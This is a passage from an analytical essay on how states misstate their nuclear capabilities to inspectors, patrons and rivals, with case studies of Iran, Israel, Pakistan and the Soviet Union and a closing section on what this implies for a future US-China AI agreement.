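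Iran boasted about its programme but still didn't declare everything to inspectors. In January 2023 they found that Iran had changed the connections between two cascades at Fordow without telling them. They also found uranium particles enriched to 83.7%. Iran said these resulted from an unintended fluctuation, and the IAEA later said it had no further questions about them, so they aren't good evidence of a secret attempt to reach weapons grade.

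In 2024 Iranian officials went further and hinted at a bomb. Ali Akbar Salehi, a former head of the nuclear programme, compared Iran's position to having made the separate parts of a car. Kamal Kharrazi, an adviser to the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, said in May that Iran hadn't decided to build a bomb but would change its doctrine if Israel threatened its existence. In November he said that Iran already had the technical ability to build one and that only Khamenei's religious ruling against nuclear weapons prevented it.

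Inspectors could confirm that Iran had the material, but they couldn't check whether it could turn that material into a working warhead. The IAEA says that since February 2021 it has been unable to verify Iran's commitments on work relevant to designing a nuclear explosive. Its director general, Rafael Grossi, reported in 2024 that Iranian statements about being able to build weapons increased his concern that Iran's declarations were incomplete. Iran presumably meant those statements for Israel and the United States, but they also hurt its standing with the inspectors, as Farrell and Gibbons's model would predict for a public claim.

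### How good was the denial?

Iran has long said it has never sought a nuclear weapon. In December 2015 the IAEA concluded that before the end of 2003 Iran had run a coordinated effort on activities relevant to making a nuclear explosive. The activities hadn't gone beyond feasibility and scientific studies, and the agency had no credible indications of such work after 2009. In May 2025 it added that three undeclared sites had belonged to a structured nuclear programme that lasted until the early 2000s.

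The denial is therefore false about the past, but the evidence doesn't contradict it for more recent years. In March 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, the US director of national intelligence, told the Senate that intelligence agencies still judged that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon. Nobody outside Iran's leadership could know whether the country would build one later.

Iran's statements were most accurate under the 2015 deal. Iran gave up about two thirds of its installed centrifuges and agreed to keep no more than 300 kilograms of enriched uranium and to enrich to no more than 3.67%. The IAEA monitored these commitments from January 2016 to May 2019 and regularly reported that Iran was within the main limits, apart from two small excesses of heavy water. Iran stood to lose sanctions relief, and inspectors were checking the figures constantly.

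President Trump withdrew the United States from the deal in May 2018. A year later Iran began to break the limits in stages, and announced the stages publicly. These announcements don't fit a simple prediction that states under an agreement understate their breaches. Iran had little reason to look compliant once it had lost most of the sanctions relief, and an open breach put more pressure on the other parties to restore it. In February 2021 Iran stopped carrying out the deal altogether, and in June 2022 it removed the IAEA's monitoring equipment. The agency says it can never restore its knowledge of how many centrifuges Iran made afterwards.

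| Iran's claim | Best evidence of the truth | Direction of error |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2003: no centrifuge tests with uranium | Iran later admitted such tests | Too low |
| 2007: fuel production on an industrial scale | 1,312 centrifuges out of a planned 50,000 | Too high |
| Before September 2009: no second enrichment plant declared | Fordow was under construction | Too low |
| 2016 to 2019: within the deal's main limits | Inspectors agreed | Close to zero |
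| 2021: enriching to 60% | Inspectors agreed | Close to zero |
| 2024: technically able to build a bomb | Had the material, but warhead skills unknown | No score |
| Never sought a bomb | Coordinated weapons research until 2003 | Too low |

### What Iran stood to gain by stopping short

Iran could still hope to benefit from its latent capability without building a bomb. The political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann, whose three mechanisms of latent deterrence are described earlier, presents evidence in *Influence without Arms* that such a capability can strengthen a country's deterrence and influence, but can also start conflicts and arms races.

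The political scientist Tristan Volpe argues in *Leveraging Latency* that a country using its ability to build a bomb as leverage has to convince others that it will move towards one if they refuse its demands and stop if they agree. The threat isn't believable if the country has too little nuclear technology, and the promise to stop isn't believable if it has too much. The best bargaining position is somewhere in between, and Iran may have been near it in 2015, when it had a large enrichment programme but could still accept limits that inspectors could check.

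Saying that it could build a bomb but doesn't want one can help Iran deter an attack. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an Iranian bomb would cause a rival 100 units of harm, and that attacking Iran would cause the rival 20. The rival should attack only if doing so lowers the chance of an Iranian bomb by more than 20 percentage points. If it puts that chance at 30% without an attack and 20% after one, attacking would prevent an expected 10 units of harm and cause 20, so the rival holds back.

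Iran's claim to be capable raises the second percentage, because bombs can't destroy what its scientists know. Kharrazi's warning that Iran would change its doctrine under threat raises it too. Iran's denial of any weapons aim is meant to hold down the first percentage. The claim and the denial work better together than either would alone, so Iran has a good reason to make both even if both are true.

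Critics of this strategy point out that the rival's estimate of the chance of a bomb without an attack may rise too. A stockpile close to weapons grade is hard to explain by civilian needs, so a rival may conclude that Iran is likely to build a bomb anyway. If its estimates become 60% without an attack and 30% after one, attacking prevents an expected loss of 30, which exceeds the cost of 20. This is the preventive attack that Debs and Monteiro's model describes. An attack can also become worthwhile without any change in the nuclear programme. At the original estimates of 30% and 20%, attacking prevents an expected loss of 10, so it is worthwhile if the cost falls from 20 to 5.

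### Twelve days in June 2025

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in non-compliance with its safeguards agreement, the treaty under which it accepts inspections. The same day, Iran told the agency that it planned to set up a new enrichment plant at Isfahan and put more advanced centrifuges into six cascades at Fordow. It publicly presented the new plant as a response to the board's vote. Iran thus declared its plans to inspectors while letting its rivals know that it was about to expand enrichment.

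Iran had stopped applying the stricter Code 3.1 in 2021, so this declaration may also have been late. In the letter, Iran described a plant that it "intends to establish", but also said design documents were ready for inspectors at the plant itself. Iran agreed to a visit the next day, which suggests there was already something there to inspect.

The inspectors never went. Israel began bombing on 13 June, the United States struck three nuclear sites on 22 June, and the attacks ended on 24 June. Inspectors had last visited Fordow on 10 June.

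The IAEA estimates that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60% on the day the bombing began. It based this estimate on information from Iran, its own inspections up to 12 June and the past output of the enrichment plants. Inspectors had verified 432.9 kilograms, or 98% of the total. The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council* reports that the uranium would be enough for ten nuclear weapons, by an IAEA yardstick, if Iran enriched it further.

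Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, wrote to the agency on 13 June that Iran would take "special measures" to protect its nuclear equipment and materials. Grossi replied that Iran had to declare any transfer of material. Iran hasn't said since then where the uranium is.

### From partial access to a second war

Inspectors got some access back. In September 2025 Grossi and Araghchi signed an agreement in Cairo on how inspections would resume. According to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*, Iran took no steps to implement the agreement and ended it on 20 November, after another critical board resolution. By late February 2026 inspectors had visited all of Iran's undamaged nuclear facilities except a power station in early construction, but none of the bombed ones.

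The IAEA reported on 27 February that satellite images showed regular vehicle traffic at the entrance to a tunnel complex at Isfahan, where Iran had stored uranium enriched to 20% and 60%. The agency couldn't tell what the vehicles were doing.

The next day the United States and Israel attacked again. The opening strikes killed Khamenei, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *غروسي يستبعد تأكيد سلمية «النووي الإيراني» في غياب المفتشين*. Kharrazi had said that only Khamenei's ruling kept Iran from a bomb, and outsiders can't check whether the new leadership feels bound by it. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) records damage in March to entrance buildings at Natanz and severe damage to a heavy-water plant. Inspectors stopped work and later returned only to the Bushehr nuclear power station.

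An interim agreement between the United States and Iran raised hopes in June. AP's *UN nuclear boss says inspectors will visit Iran sites* (2026) reports that Grossi indicated his inspectors would visit the enrichment sites, but that Iran said the visits would happen only after a final deal. By November there was no final deal, and inspectors still hadn't been back.

On 9 September 2026 the IAEA's board voted 23 to three, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the UN Security Council for the first time in 20 years. Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026) reports that an Iranian spokesman denied any non-compliance and said that what the board called non-compliance stemmed from the American and Israeli attacks. The dispute over access did begin with the attacks, but the breach that the board referred concerned uranium traces at undeclared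 sites, and the board had made that finding the day before the attacks began.

### Did Iran look too strong or too weak?

The case that Iran looked too strong rests on its uranium. Its stock of uranium enriched to 60% grew from about 182 kilograms in November 2024 to 409 kilograms in May 2025. When the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, announced the attack on Iran, he said that it had enough enriched uranium for nine bombs and had recently taken steps to turn it into weapons. The nine-bomb figure roughly matches the IAEA's measurements, but the claim about recent steps went beyond what American intelligence had said in March. A government starting a war also has reason to exaggerate the danger.

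But Iran had also become easier to attack. In 2024 Israel badly weakened Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed group that Iran had counted on to retaliate if Iran was attacked, and damaged Iran's air defences. That December, Iran's ally Bashar al-Assad lost power in Syria. In the example above, these losses reduce the harm an attacker can expect to suffer, while the growing stockpile increases what it gains by attacking. Since both changes happened within about a year, we can't tell from the timing of the June 2025 attack which mattered more.

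The 2026 war fits the second explanation better. Iran's three known working enrichment plants were already destroyed or badly damaged, so it looked less capable than it had for years. Its missing uranium could still have worried the attackers, and Trump has long insisted that the war was meant to stop Iran from building a bomb. But the attackers have launched no major strikes on nuclear sites since June 2025, according to The Times of Israel's *US, European powers press Iran to end ‘stonewalling’ on nuclear site inspections*. There was less left to hit, but killing the supreme leader at the start also suggests that they wanted more than to delay the nuclear programme.

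A third possibility is that Iran's claims hardly mattered. The attackers could learn the size of the stockpile from the inspectors' reports, published every few months, and they had their own intelligence. Iran's statements could mainly have influenced what its rivals thought it intended, but its record of concealment had already weakened its denials, as Iraq's record had weakened Iraq's.

The most plausible account combines all three. Iran had moved into a dangerous position between weakness and deterrence, probably mainly because of its measured stockpile and the loss of its allies. The hints of 2024 may have made things slightly worse by giving its rivals another reason to doubt the denial, but no direct evidence shows that they changed anyone's decision.

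The bombing of Iran was a serious failure for latent deterrence, though it doesn't show that the strategy never worked. Iran had enriched uranium to 60% for four years before the bombing, and its latent capability may have helped delay an attack during that time. It's equally possible that Hezbollah's rockets deterred an attack instead.

### Unverified is not the same as diverted

In a report of 13 November 2026, Grossi wrote that the IAEA "is not able to conclude that there has been no diversion" of declared material from peaceful use. The agency says it can't rule out that Iran moved its uranium into a weapons programme, because it hasn't seen the material for more than a year, but it hasn't found that Iran did so.

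Asharq Al-Awsat's *غروسي* reports that Grossi said on 18 November that the IAEA can't say where the material is or what has happened to it. The figure of 440.9 kilograms is therefore an estimate for one day in June 2025, not a measure of Iran's current stock. Some of the uranium may be buried, some may be lost, and Iran may have moved some. The IAEA has said it believes more than 200 kilograms remain at one site.

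Even less is known about the Isfahan enrichment plant. The agency told its members in November that it didn't know the plant's exact location or whether it contained nuclear material. Diplomats believe it is in the Isfahan tunnels, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). In February Iran had said the plant had come under attack, but inspectors couldn't confirm this. Iran's original announcement gets no score because the plant it described may have been nearly finished, an empty hall or something in between.

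Iran's refusal of access would have been stronger evidence of diversion before the bombing. Suppose an inspector thinks there is a 20% chance that Iran has diverted uranium, and that Iran would always refuse access if it had. In peacetime, Iran might refuse one time in five even if it had diverted nothing, so a refusal would raise the inspector's estimate to 56%. If Iran expects more air strikes, it might refuse four times in five even if it had diverted nothing, so a refusal would raise the estimate only to 24%. The attacks may also have given Iran a new reason to want a bomb, in which case the inspector should start from a figure above 20%.

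Refusing inspections also hurts Iran. While inspectors were measuring the stockpile, rivals could at least see that the uranium was still at declared sites. Now Iran cannot support a denial even if it is true, and its rivals have to plan for what it might have.

### Why Iran keeps inspectors out

Iran accuses the United States and Israel of using the inspectors' legal authority as cover for military strikes, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. In a November statement to IAEA members, Iran asked whether the demand to inspect bombed sites could have any purpose except gathering intelligence for another attack, Lebanon 24's *الغرب يضغط على إيران للسماح باستئناف عمليات التفتيش في مواقع نووية* reports. Its deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, said the aim was probably to find out how well American weapons had worked.

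The dates help Iran's argument, because Israel attacked the day after the board's finding of June 2025, and the second war began the day after the IAEA's report of February 2026. Attacks on that scale take much longer than a day to prepare, so the findings can't have prompted the planning, but they could still have made the attacks easier to justify. Grossi told the board on the first day of the bombing that nuclear facilities must never be attacked.

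Iran reasonably fears another attack, and keeping inspectors out makes its surviving uranium harder to bomb. But it would also hide any work on a weapon, so Iran's fear doesn't show what it is protecting. The United States has made matters worse by offering a $20 million reward for information about the programme. Iran said the reward could turn inspectors into spies, and Grossi had to promise that inspectors would try to protect confidential information.

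The two sides also disagree about when full inspections should resume. Iran, Russia and China said in November that this could happen only after the attacks and threats had ended and Iran had received credible guarantees, according to Israel National News' *Iran's enriched uranium raises alarm as Western powers demand inspections*. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" and said there was no technical reason for the delay. The IAEA maintains that Iran can't make its legal duties depend on the removal of threats, but it has proposed gradual steps because it cannot compel access.

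### Washington's claim of "obliteration"

Trump said in 2025 that the strikes had "obliterated" Iran's nuclear programme, but he had a motive to overstate their success because he had ordered American forces to take part. His claim is nearly true of the three known enrichment plants but overstates the damage to the programme as a whole. According to ThePrint, the IAEA and Western powers believed in February 2026 that most of the uranium enriched to 60% was still intact. The American government's actions also cast doubt on the claim, since it kept demanding that Iran give up the uranium, fought another war in the name of preventing a bomb and offered money for information.

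Iranian officials have partly supported the American account by saying that the damage stopped enrichment. This isn't independent confirmation, because Iran also gains if people believe that little is left to bomb. Grossi provided better evidence in October 2026, when he said there were no signs of Iran trying to repair or rebuild the damaged sites. His evidence came from outside those sites, however, and can't rule out work in a place the agency doesn't know about.

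### The threat to leave the treaty

Iran is now making a new version of its old argument. TASS's *Iran's Parliament ready to expedite legislation on NPT withdrawal* reports that Ebrahim Azizi, head of the Iranian parliament's national security commission, said on 23 November 2026 that members had drafted bills to leave the NPT and could pass one quickly if the state decided to. Komsomolskaya Pravda's *Законопроекты уже готовы* reports that on 12 November the Assembly of Experts, which chooses the supreme leader, called for a review of Iran's defence doctrine. The foreign ministry confirmed that officials were discussing withdrawal but said Iran remained in the treaty and was meeting its obligations.

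The bills make the threat slightly more credible than a speech would, but they are easy to draft and abandon. They are evidence that Iran wants others to think it might leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but very weak evidence of whether it has started work on a bomb. Iran's claim that it is meeting its obligations is easier to judge. Its safeguards agreement requires it to account to inspectors for the bombed plants and the uranium they held, and it has not done so. The claim is therefore false even if the uranium has not moved since inspectors last saw it.

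## Do Israel, Pakistan and the Soviet Union fit the same pattern?

They mostly do. Israel and Pakistan understated their weapons work to the United States, while the Soviet Union, which had no inspectors to satisfy, claimed far more missiles than it had. But neither Israel nor Pakistan had joined the NPT, so no arms agreement gave them a reason to look weak. Their reason was that the United States supplied them with weapons or aid and attached nuclear conditions. A patron like this can do much of an inspector's work, but it can also choose not to find out what the state is doing.

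### The visitors at Dimona

Israel built its nuclear complex near Dimona, in the Negev desert, under a secret 1957 agreement with France. The complex had a reactor that could make plutonium and an underground reprocessing plant six storeys deep. American intelligence discovered the project in late 1960. Prime Minister David Ben-Gurion then told parliament that the reactor was for research, and in 1963 President John F. Kennedy pressed Israel into accepting regular visits by American scientists. Cohen and Burr (2025), in *How Israel Deceived the U.S. and Built the Bomb*, count eight visits between 1961 and 1969.

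The visitors were mainly looking for a reprocessing plant. In September 1963 the new prime minister, Levi Eshkol, told senior ministers he feared they would find the one Israel was building. Four months later, the Israeli hosts told the visitors that they had indefinitely postponed a plan for a small reprocessing plant, and showed them the space where it would have stood. *How Israel Built a Nuclear Program Right Under the Americans' Noses* (Cohen and Burr, 2021) describes both events.

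| Visit | What the Americans concluded | What Israel was doing |
|---|---|---|
| January 1965 | No weapons programme possible in the near term | Completing the reprocessing plant that year |
| 1966 | A "bare possibility" of 3 kilograms of plutonium | Starting to produce weapons-grade plutonium |
| April 1967 | No reprocessing plant at Dimona, finished or unfinished | About to assemble its first nuclear devices |

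Israel controlled what the American scientists could see. Before the 1965 visit, the State Department asked for two days at the site, full access to operating records and the right to make independent measurements. Eshkol refused because he wanted the Americans to come as invited guests, not inspectors. The team got ten hours, and its hosts ended the visit before it had seen inside every building. The journalist Seymour Hersh later wrote that Israel showed visitors a fake control room, though his Israeli sources were anonymous.

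Some American officials had the right answer anyway. In December 1960 an intelligence committee reported that the project included a reprocessing plant, but later estimates assumed that Israel would still have to decide to build one, which Cohen and Burr call a mystery. In March 1967 the State Department's intelligence bureau passed on reports from sources in Tel Aviv that Israel had a reprocessing plant at Dimona or would soon finish one. Nobody knows whether the team that visited in April had heard about these reports.

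### What "introduce" meant

The Americans also wanted to use the visits to calm Egypt. Kennedy had told President Gamal Abdel Nasser that Dimona appeared to be peaceful, and Lyndon Johnson meant to do the same. Eshkol insisted that it was far better to keep Nasser guessing, according to documents described by the Jewish Virtual Library. He wanted the United States to be sure about Dimona while Egypt remained unsure, which was possible only if the Americans kept their conclusions private.

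Israel used the same public promise to address both its rivals and American officials. From 1965 it repeatedly promised not to be the first to introduce nuclear weapons into the Middle East. JTA's *Premier Eshkol Says Israel Has No Atomic Arms; Speaks in Parliament* reports that Eshkol repeated the promise in parliament after Nasser had threatened a preventive war, and added that Israel had no atomic arms. An American official could take this as a promise not to build a bomb. An Egyptian general might notice that countries rarely promise to hold back weapons they could never make, and that Israel may still introduce them very soon after another country does.

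The word "introduce" was ambiguous. In 1966 the American secretary of state, Dean Rusk, objected that the promise might still permit something like "eight months of pregnancy", according to the Jewish Virtual Library's *Lyndon Johnson Administration*. Burr and Cohen (2014) describe how the two governments argued over the word in November 1968, when Israel was buying American F-4 Phantom jets. The Israeli ambassador, Yitzhak Rabin, said that, in his personal view, a country introduced nuclear weapons by testing one or publicly acknowledging that it had them. Paul Warnke, an assistant secretary of defense, replied that having all the physical components counted as introduction. The letters that completed the sale left each government with its own definition.

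Israel had assembled two or three devices on the eve of the June 1967 war, which already broke its promise under Warnke's definition but not under Rabin's. Whether the promise is scored as kept or broken would therefore depend mostly on which definition the scorer preferred.

### A patron that stopped asking

The formula was useful only as long as nobody insisted on a plain answer. On 29 July 1969 Elliot Richardson, the under secretary of state, and David Packard, the deputy secretary of defense, asked Rabin for an assurance that "not introduce" meant "not possess". Rabin brought a reply in October, which Richardson (1969) passed on to President Richard Nixon in *Israel's Nuclear Program*. Israel took introduction to mean turning a non-nuclear-weapon country into a nuclear-weapon country. Rabin added only that this followed the language of the NPT, which defines a nuclear-weapon state as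 one that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Read literally, his answer would have let Israel build any number of bombs without introducing nuclear weapons.

The United States could have pressed Israel harder. In a study released with Richardson's memo, the Defense Department proposed threatening Israel's supply of conventional weapons and put the chance of getting assurances without a public confrontation at about 75%. The State Department feared that this would make Israel build nuclear weapons faster. Nixon refused to use the Phantoms as leverage, and his national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, wrote that "public knowledge is almost as dangerous as possession itself."

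Nixon met Prime Minister Golda Meir alone on 26 September 1969. No record of their conversation has surfaced, but later documents suggest that Meir promised not to test a weapon, declare one or let the programme become visible, according to the National Security Archive's *Israel Crosses the Threshold* (2006). The White House then stopped pressing Israel. It also ended the visits to Dimona without telling lower-level officials, one of whom was still trying to arrange another visit in June 1970. In 1975 the State Department refused to tell Congress that it was certain Israel had the bomb, although American intelligence was convinced of it.

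After the last visit, in July 1969, the visiting scientists complained that their own government wasn't prepared to support a real inspection in which they could ask "directly pertinent questions". This makes it hard to say how much of Israel's success came from deceiving the Americans and how much from their reluctance to investigate. Cohen and Burr leave open whether every American official was fooled.

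It is also unclear whether the ambiguity deterred anyone. Egypt and Syria attacked Israel in October 1973, although they mainly wanted to recover land they had lost in 1967 and may have thought that aim too limited to provoke a nuclear response.

### Pakistan's two messages

Pakistan wanted to deter India, its main rival, which had tested a nuclear device in 1974. It also wanted American aid, which was generous in the 1980s because Pakistan was helping the United States fight Soviet forces in Afghanistan. In 1985 Congress passed the Pressler Amendment, which required the president to certify each year, as a condition of that aid, that Pakistan "does not possess a nuclear explosive device" and that the aid would reduce the risk of its developing one (Los Angeles Times, 1992).

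Pakistan's leaders played down their nuclear program to the Americans. The Wilson Center's *New Documents Spotlight Reagan-era Tensions over Pakistani Nuclear Program* describes a meeting in July 1982, when Washington sent Vernon Walters, a former deputy director of the CIA, to confront General Muhammad Zia-ul-Haq, Pakistan's military ruler, with evidence that Pakistan was secretly buying technology for nuclear weapons. Zia denied everything. According to the Pakistani newspaper Dawn, Walters reported that either Zia didn't know or he was "the most superb and patriotic liar I have ever met". By June 1983 the State Department knew that Pakistan had an active weapons project, so Zia's denial had understated the program.

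The strong message came in 1987. That January, a huge Indian army exercise brought both countries' troops to the border. A. Q. Khan, who ran Pakistan's enrichment laboratory, indicated in an interview with the Indian journalist Kuldip Nayar that the CIA was right to think Pakistan had the bomb. The London *Observer* published the interview on 1 March, and Khan soon disowned it. Later that month, Zia told *Time* magazine that Pakistan could build a bomb whenever it wished.

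Khan was a useful person to deliver this message. India had to take him seriously because he knew the programme from the inside, but he held no political office, so the government could deny that he spoke for it. It is still unclear whether the government arranged the interview. Khan liked publicity and may simply have been boasting. The interview appeared too late to affect the crisis much, because India and Pakistan had agreed in early February to start pulling their troops back.

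Some of the boasts were official, since Zia was president, but he chose his words more carefully than Khan. The Pressler Amendment made the aid depend on whether Pakistan possessed a device, so Zia could say that his country could build one without admitting to anything that would stop the aid. Khan's claims went beyond what a Pakistani official could safely say under that law.

India and the United States both heard all of these statements, so Pakistan wasn't telling each of them a separate story. It gained from the doubt that its contradictions created, and contradictions can create doubt as well as Arland's silence can. Suppose Khan's interview and the official denials together leave everyone thinking there is a 50% chance that Pakistan has a bomb. India has to plan for one, while an American president who wants to certify can still point to the denials.

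Fear of India had once given Pakistan a reason to hide its programme. *The United States and the Pakistani Bomb, 1984-1985* (Burr, 2015) reports that American officials worried in those years that India might strike first at Pakistan's nuclear plants. By 1987 Pakistan was closer to a bomb, so the programme's growth may partly explain the change in tone, as it may in North Korea.

### The American certificate

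The most important statement playing down Pakistan's nuclear capability came from the White House. In July 1987 the authorities arrested Arshed Pervez, a Pakistani, on charges of illegal nuclear purchasing. The smuggling network had Islamabad's approval and money, according to the National Security Archive's *Arrest of Arshed Pervez Sparked Reagan Administration Debate over Sanctions* (2013). Kenneth Adelman, head of the US arms control agency, wanted to cut off aid to Pakistan. The country had already crossed an American "red line" on uranium enrichment, according to document summaries from the University of Maryland. Secretary of State George Shultz recommended certifying that Pakistan had no nuclear device. On 17 December Reagan (1987), in *Letter, President Reagan to Speaker of the House, Enclosing Presidential Determination*, told Congress he had concluded that it did not possess one.

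This may have been literally true. The law applied only to a finished device, and a country that kept all the parts in separate rooms might pass. But Congress could learn very little from it about how close Pakistan was to a bomb. Congress could learn even less if Dawn's *The correct narrative on Pressler* (2017) is right that Washington had indicated to Pakistan that it would get its certificates for as long as the aid package ran, because the president would then have signed them in any case.

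The certificates stopped in October 1990. According to Dawn, the CIA believed by then that Pakistan had machined uranium metal into bomb cores, and Robert Gates, the deputy national security adviser, had warned that President George H. W. Bush couldn't certify unless Pakistan melted them down. Pakistan lost its military aid, and the United States held back 28 F-16 fighters that Pakistan had ordered, Pressler told the Senate (Congressional Record, 1995).

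Many Pakistanis instead think the certificates ended because the United States no longer needed Pakistan once the Soviet army had left Afghanistan. The timing only partly supports this. The last Soviet troops left in February 1989, but Bush still issued a certificate later that year, after Prime Minister Benazir Bhutto had lobbied him in Washington. So the withdrawal alone didn't end the certificates, though it meant the United States had much less to lose by refusing one. If Pakistan made its first cores only around that time, Khan's claim in 1987 was premature, while Zia's was about right.

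### Khrushchev's missiles

The Soviet Union had strong reasons to boast between 1957 and 1961, because the United States had far more bombers and no agreement required Moscow to show anyone its missiles. In August 1957 the news agency TASS truthfully announced the successful test of an intercontinental missile, and within weeks the same kind of rocket launched the first two Sputnik satellites. American intelligence agencies judged that the missile programme had an extremely high priority and might be a crash programme, according to a CIA history (1975).

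The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, then made claims that were much less true. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, he said that his country was turning out missiles "like sausages", though he knew it was not. The first Soviet intercontinental missile was enormous, slow to fuel and very hard to deploy, and historians usually put the number of launch pads ready for war at between four and six. Sputnik probably made the exaggeration easier to believe, since everyone could see that Soviet engineers had done something remarkable.

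American analysts had little evidence to check Khrushchev's claims against. Air Force intelligence believed the Soviet Union had a very large number of missile sites in use or under construction, and Khrushchev's public statements increased the alarm, according to a Defense Department history. In September 1961, a new estimate, which appears in the State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces*, sharply lowered the count to 10 to 25 launchers, which was probably still too high. Khrushchev had been exaggerating the force that could reach the United States, but the estimate found strong support for earlier figures on medium-range missiles, which could hit Europe.

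Agents, intercepted signals and photographs had closed the gap in American knowledge by late 1961. Gresham, a writer on military history, gives the Corona spy satellites much of the credit for making the yearly estimates believable. That October, Roswell Gilpatric, a senior Pentagon official, announced that the United States was well ahead.

By then Khrushchev's boasts had brought him a few years of prestige, but they had also helped to justify an American build-up. Kennedy had campaigned in 1960 on a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour, and in 1961 he sped up work on Polaris submarines and Minuteman missiles. In a speech quoted in the JFK Library's *50th Anniversary of the Missile Gap Controversy*, he admitted that the evidence was uncertain and said, "I want us to err on the side of security." The boasts weren't the only cause of the build-up. The Air Force had its own reasons to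 believe in a large Soviet force, and the United States went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles, most of them after its officials knew that the gap was in their favour.

The Soviet case fits the prediction that states overstate their strength when they have no inspectors to satisfy, but it doesn't show why. Inspectors give a government a reason to look weak, and they also count its weapons, which makes it hard to look falsely strong. Khrushchev had no inspectors, so neither effect applied to him, and his boasts don't show which one matters more.

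Khrushchev's behaviour a year later shows that a state may also understate its weapons when it is under no arms agreement. In 1962 the Soviet Union secretly shipped missiles to Cuba while its officials assured the Americans that it was sending only defensive arms. Khrushchev had earlier boasted about missiles he didn't have, but he hid the ones sent to Cuba because they were vulnerable until they were ready to fire.

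### The nuclear cases side by side

| Case | Audience | Pressure | Claim | Direction of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq, 1991–2003 | UN inspectors | Get sanctions lifted | No banned weapons or programmes | Too low at first, later close to zero |
| North Korea, 1992–2022 | Negotiators and inspectors; later rivals | Win concessions; later deter attack | No enrichment; later a hydrogen bomb and new missiles | Too low, later often too high |
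| Iran, 2003–2024 | Inspectors and rivals | Avoid sanctions and attack, but keep leverage | Never sought a bomb, but advanced in enrichment | Too low on weapons work; enrichment first too high, then accurate |
| Israel, 1961–1969 | American visitors | Keep a patron's support | Dimona is for peaceful research | Too low |
| Israel, since 1965 | Arab states and the United States | Deter without provoking | Won't be the first to "introduce" nuclear weapons | No score |
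| Pakistan, 1982 | United States | Keep aid | No weapons effort | Too low |
| Pakistan, 1987 (Khan) | India | Deter attack | Has the bomb | Probably too high |
| Pakistan, 1987 (Zia) | India and the United States | Deter attack and keep aid | Could build a bomb at will | Close to zero |
| Soviet Union, 1957–1961 | United States | Deter attack, gain prestige | Mass-produces intercontinental missiles | Too high |

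The audience predicts these errors better than the treaty does. Israel and Pakistan made some of the plainest understatements in the table without being bound by an arms agreement, because the listener could withhold something they needed. States boasted mostly to rivals, who might attack but had nothing to withhold.

Patrons complicate this because they decide how hard to look. Iraq's inspectors had a mandate to find weapons, and they kept searching until they found undeclared ones. The Americans at Dimona had one day, and their government didn't want a quarrel. A false declaration may survive for years because the truth would be inconvenient for the people checking it. Outsiders who see a clean report need to know who wrote it and what consequences they would have faced for writing a different one.

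### What the famous cases leave out

Historians know these six countries well because something went wrong or a secret became public, so the six are a poor sample. Most members of the NPT file accounts of their nuclear material every year, and historians rarely write about the correct ones. The table therefore makes official claims look less accurate than they usually are.

The known cases may also give the wrong balance between overstatements and understatements. Suppose governments made 100 of each, and outsiders eventually exposed 80 of the overstatements and 20 of the understatements. The record would show four overstatements for every understatement, although the two were equally common. Understatements could instead be overrepresented among famous cases, since a hidden bomb programme makes a better story than an inflated missile count. The size of either effect is unknown.

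Israel's case shows how long the truth can take to come out. Outsiders had public proof of the reprocessing plant only in 1986, when Mordechai Vanunu, who had worked at Dimona, described it to a British newspaper. They learned of the devices assembled in 1967 only in 2017, when a participant's testimony appeared after his death. Anyone who had drawn up this table in 1968 would have marked Israel's account of Dimona as accurate and cited several American reports as proof.

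Some of the table's "close to zero" entries may be wrong, and some countries that belong in the table may be missing. If a state built a bomb in secret, never tested it and dismantled it without telling anyone, historians would count it among the countries that never had one. Assuming that every denial hides something would not solve this problem, as the search for Iraq's weapons in 2003 showed.

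## How would the two pressures act on a state under an AI agreement?

The two pressures would probably push different claims in different directions. A government would have reason to declare less computing power than it has, and to exaggerate both its overall strength and how well it controls its models. No agreement yet caps AI capability, so these are predictions from the two-audience theory and the nuclear cases.

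### What the United States and China have agreed

The United States and China have agreed to talk about AI and to warn each other about incidents, which falls well short of arms limitation. *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that American officials went to earlier talks in Switzerland in 2024 to discuss runaway AI, but the Chinese side dismissed the danger as almost theoretical and turned to American export controls. Jake Sullivan, the US national security adviser at the time, said Beijing sees any American proposal to limit a capability as "a trap". A government that thinks this way has less reason to report honestly on whatever the limit covers.

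That November, the two governments nevertheless agreed to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. The Trump administration showed little interest in going further until the spring of 2026, when Mythos, a model from the American company Anthropic that was unusually good at hacking, alarmed both governments.

At a summit in Washington in September 2026, Trump and the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, agreed to hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two governments' texts, which are nearly identical. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House called the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, and said both sides had agreed to use that term. The Chinese text still used "AI".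 The difference is harmless, but it shows how easily two governments can describe one agreement differently when each publishes its own version.

The channel had few rules at first. Berkowitz notes that it wasn't clear which incidents would be serious enough to report. 玉渊谭天's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* listed what the two sides still had to settle, including what counts as a serious risk, how quickly each must report an incident, and what happens if one doesn't. Paul Triolo, a technology policy specialist, points out in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each government would first have to make its own companies report to it.

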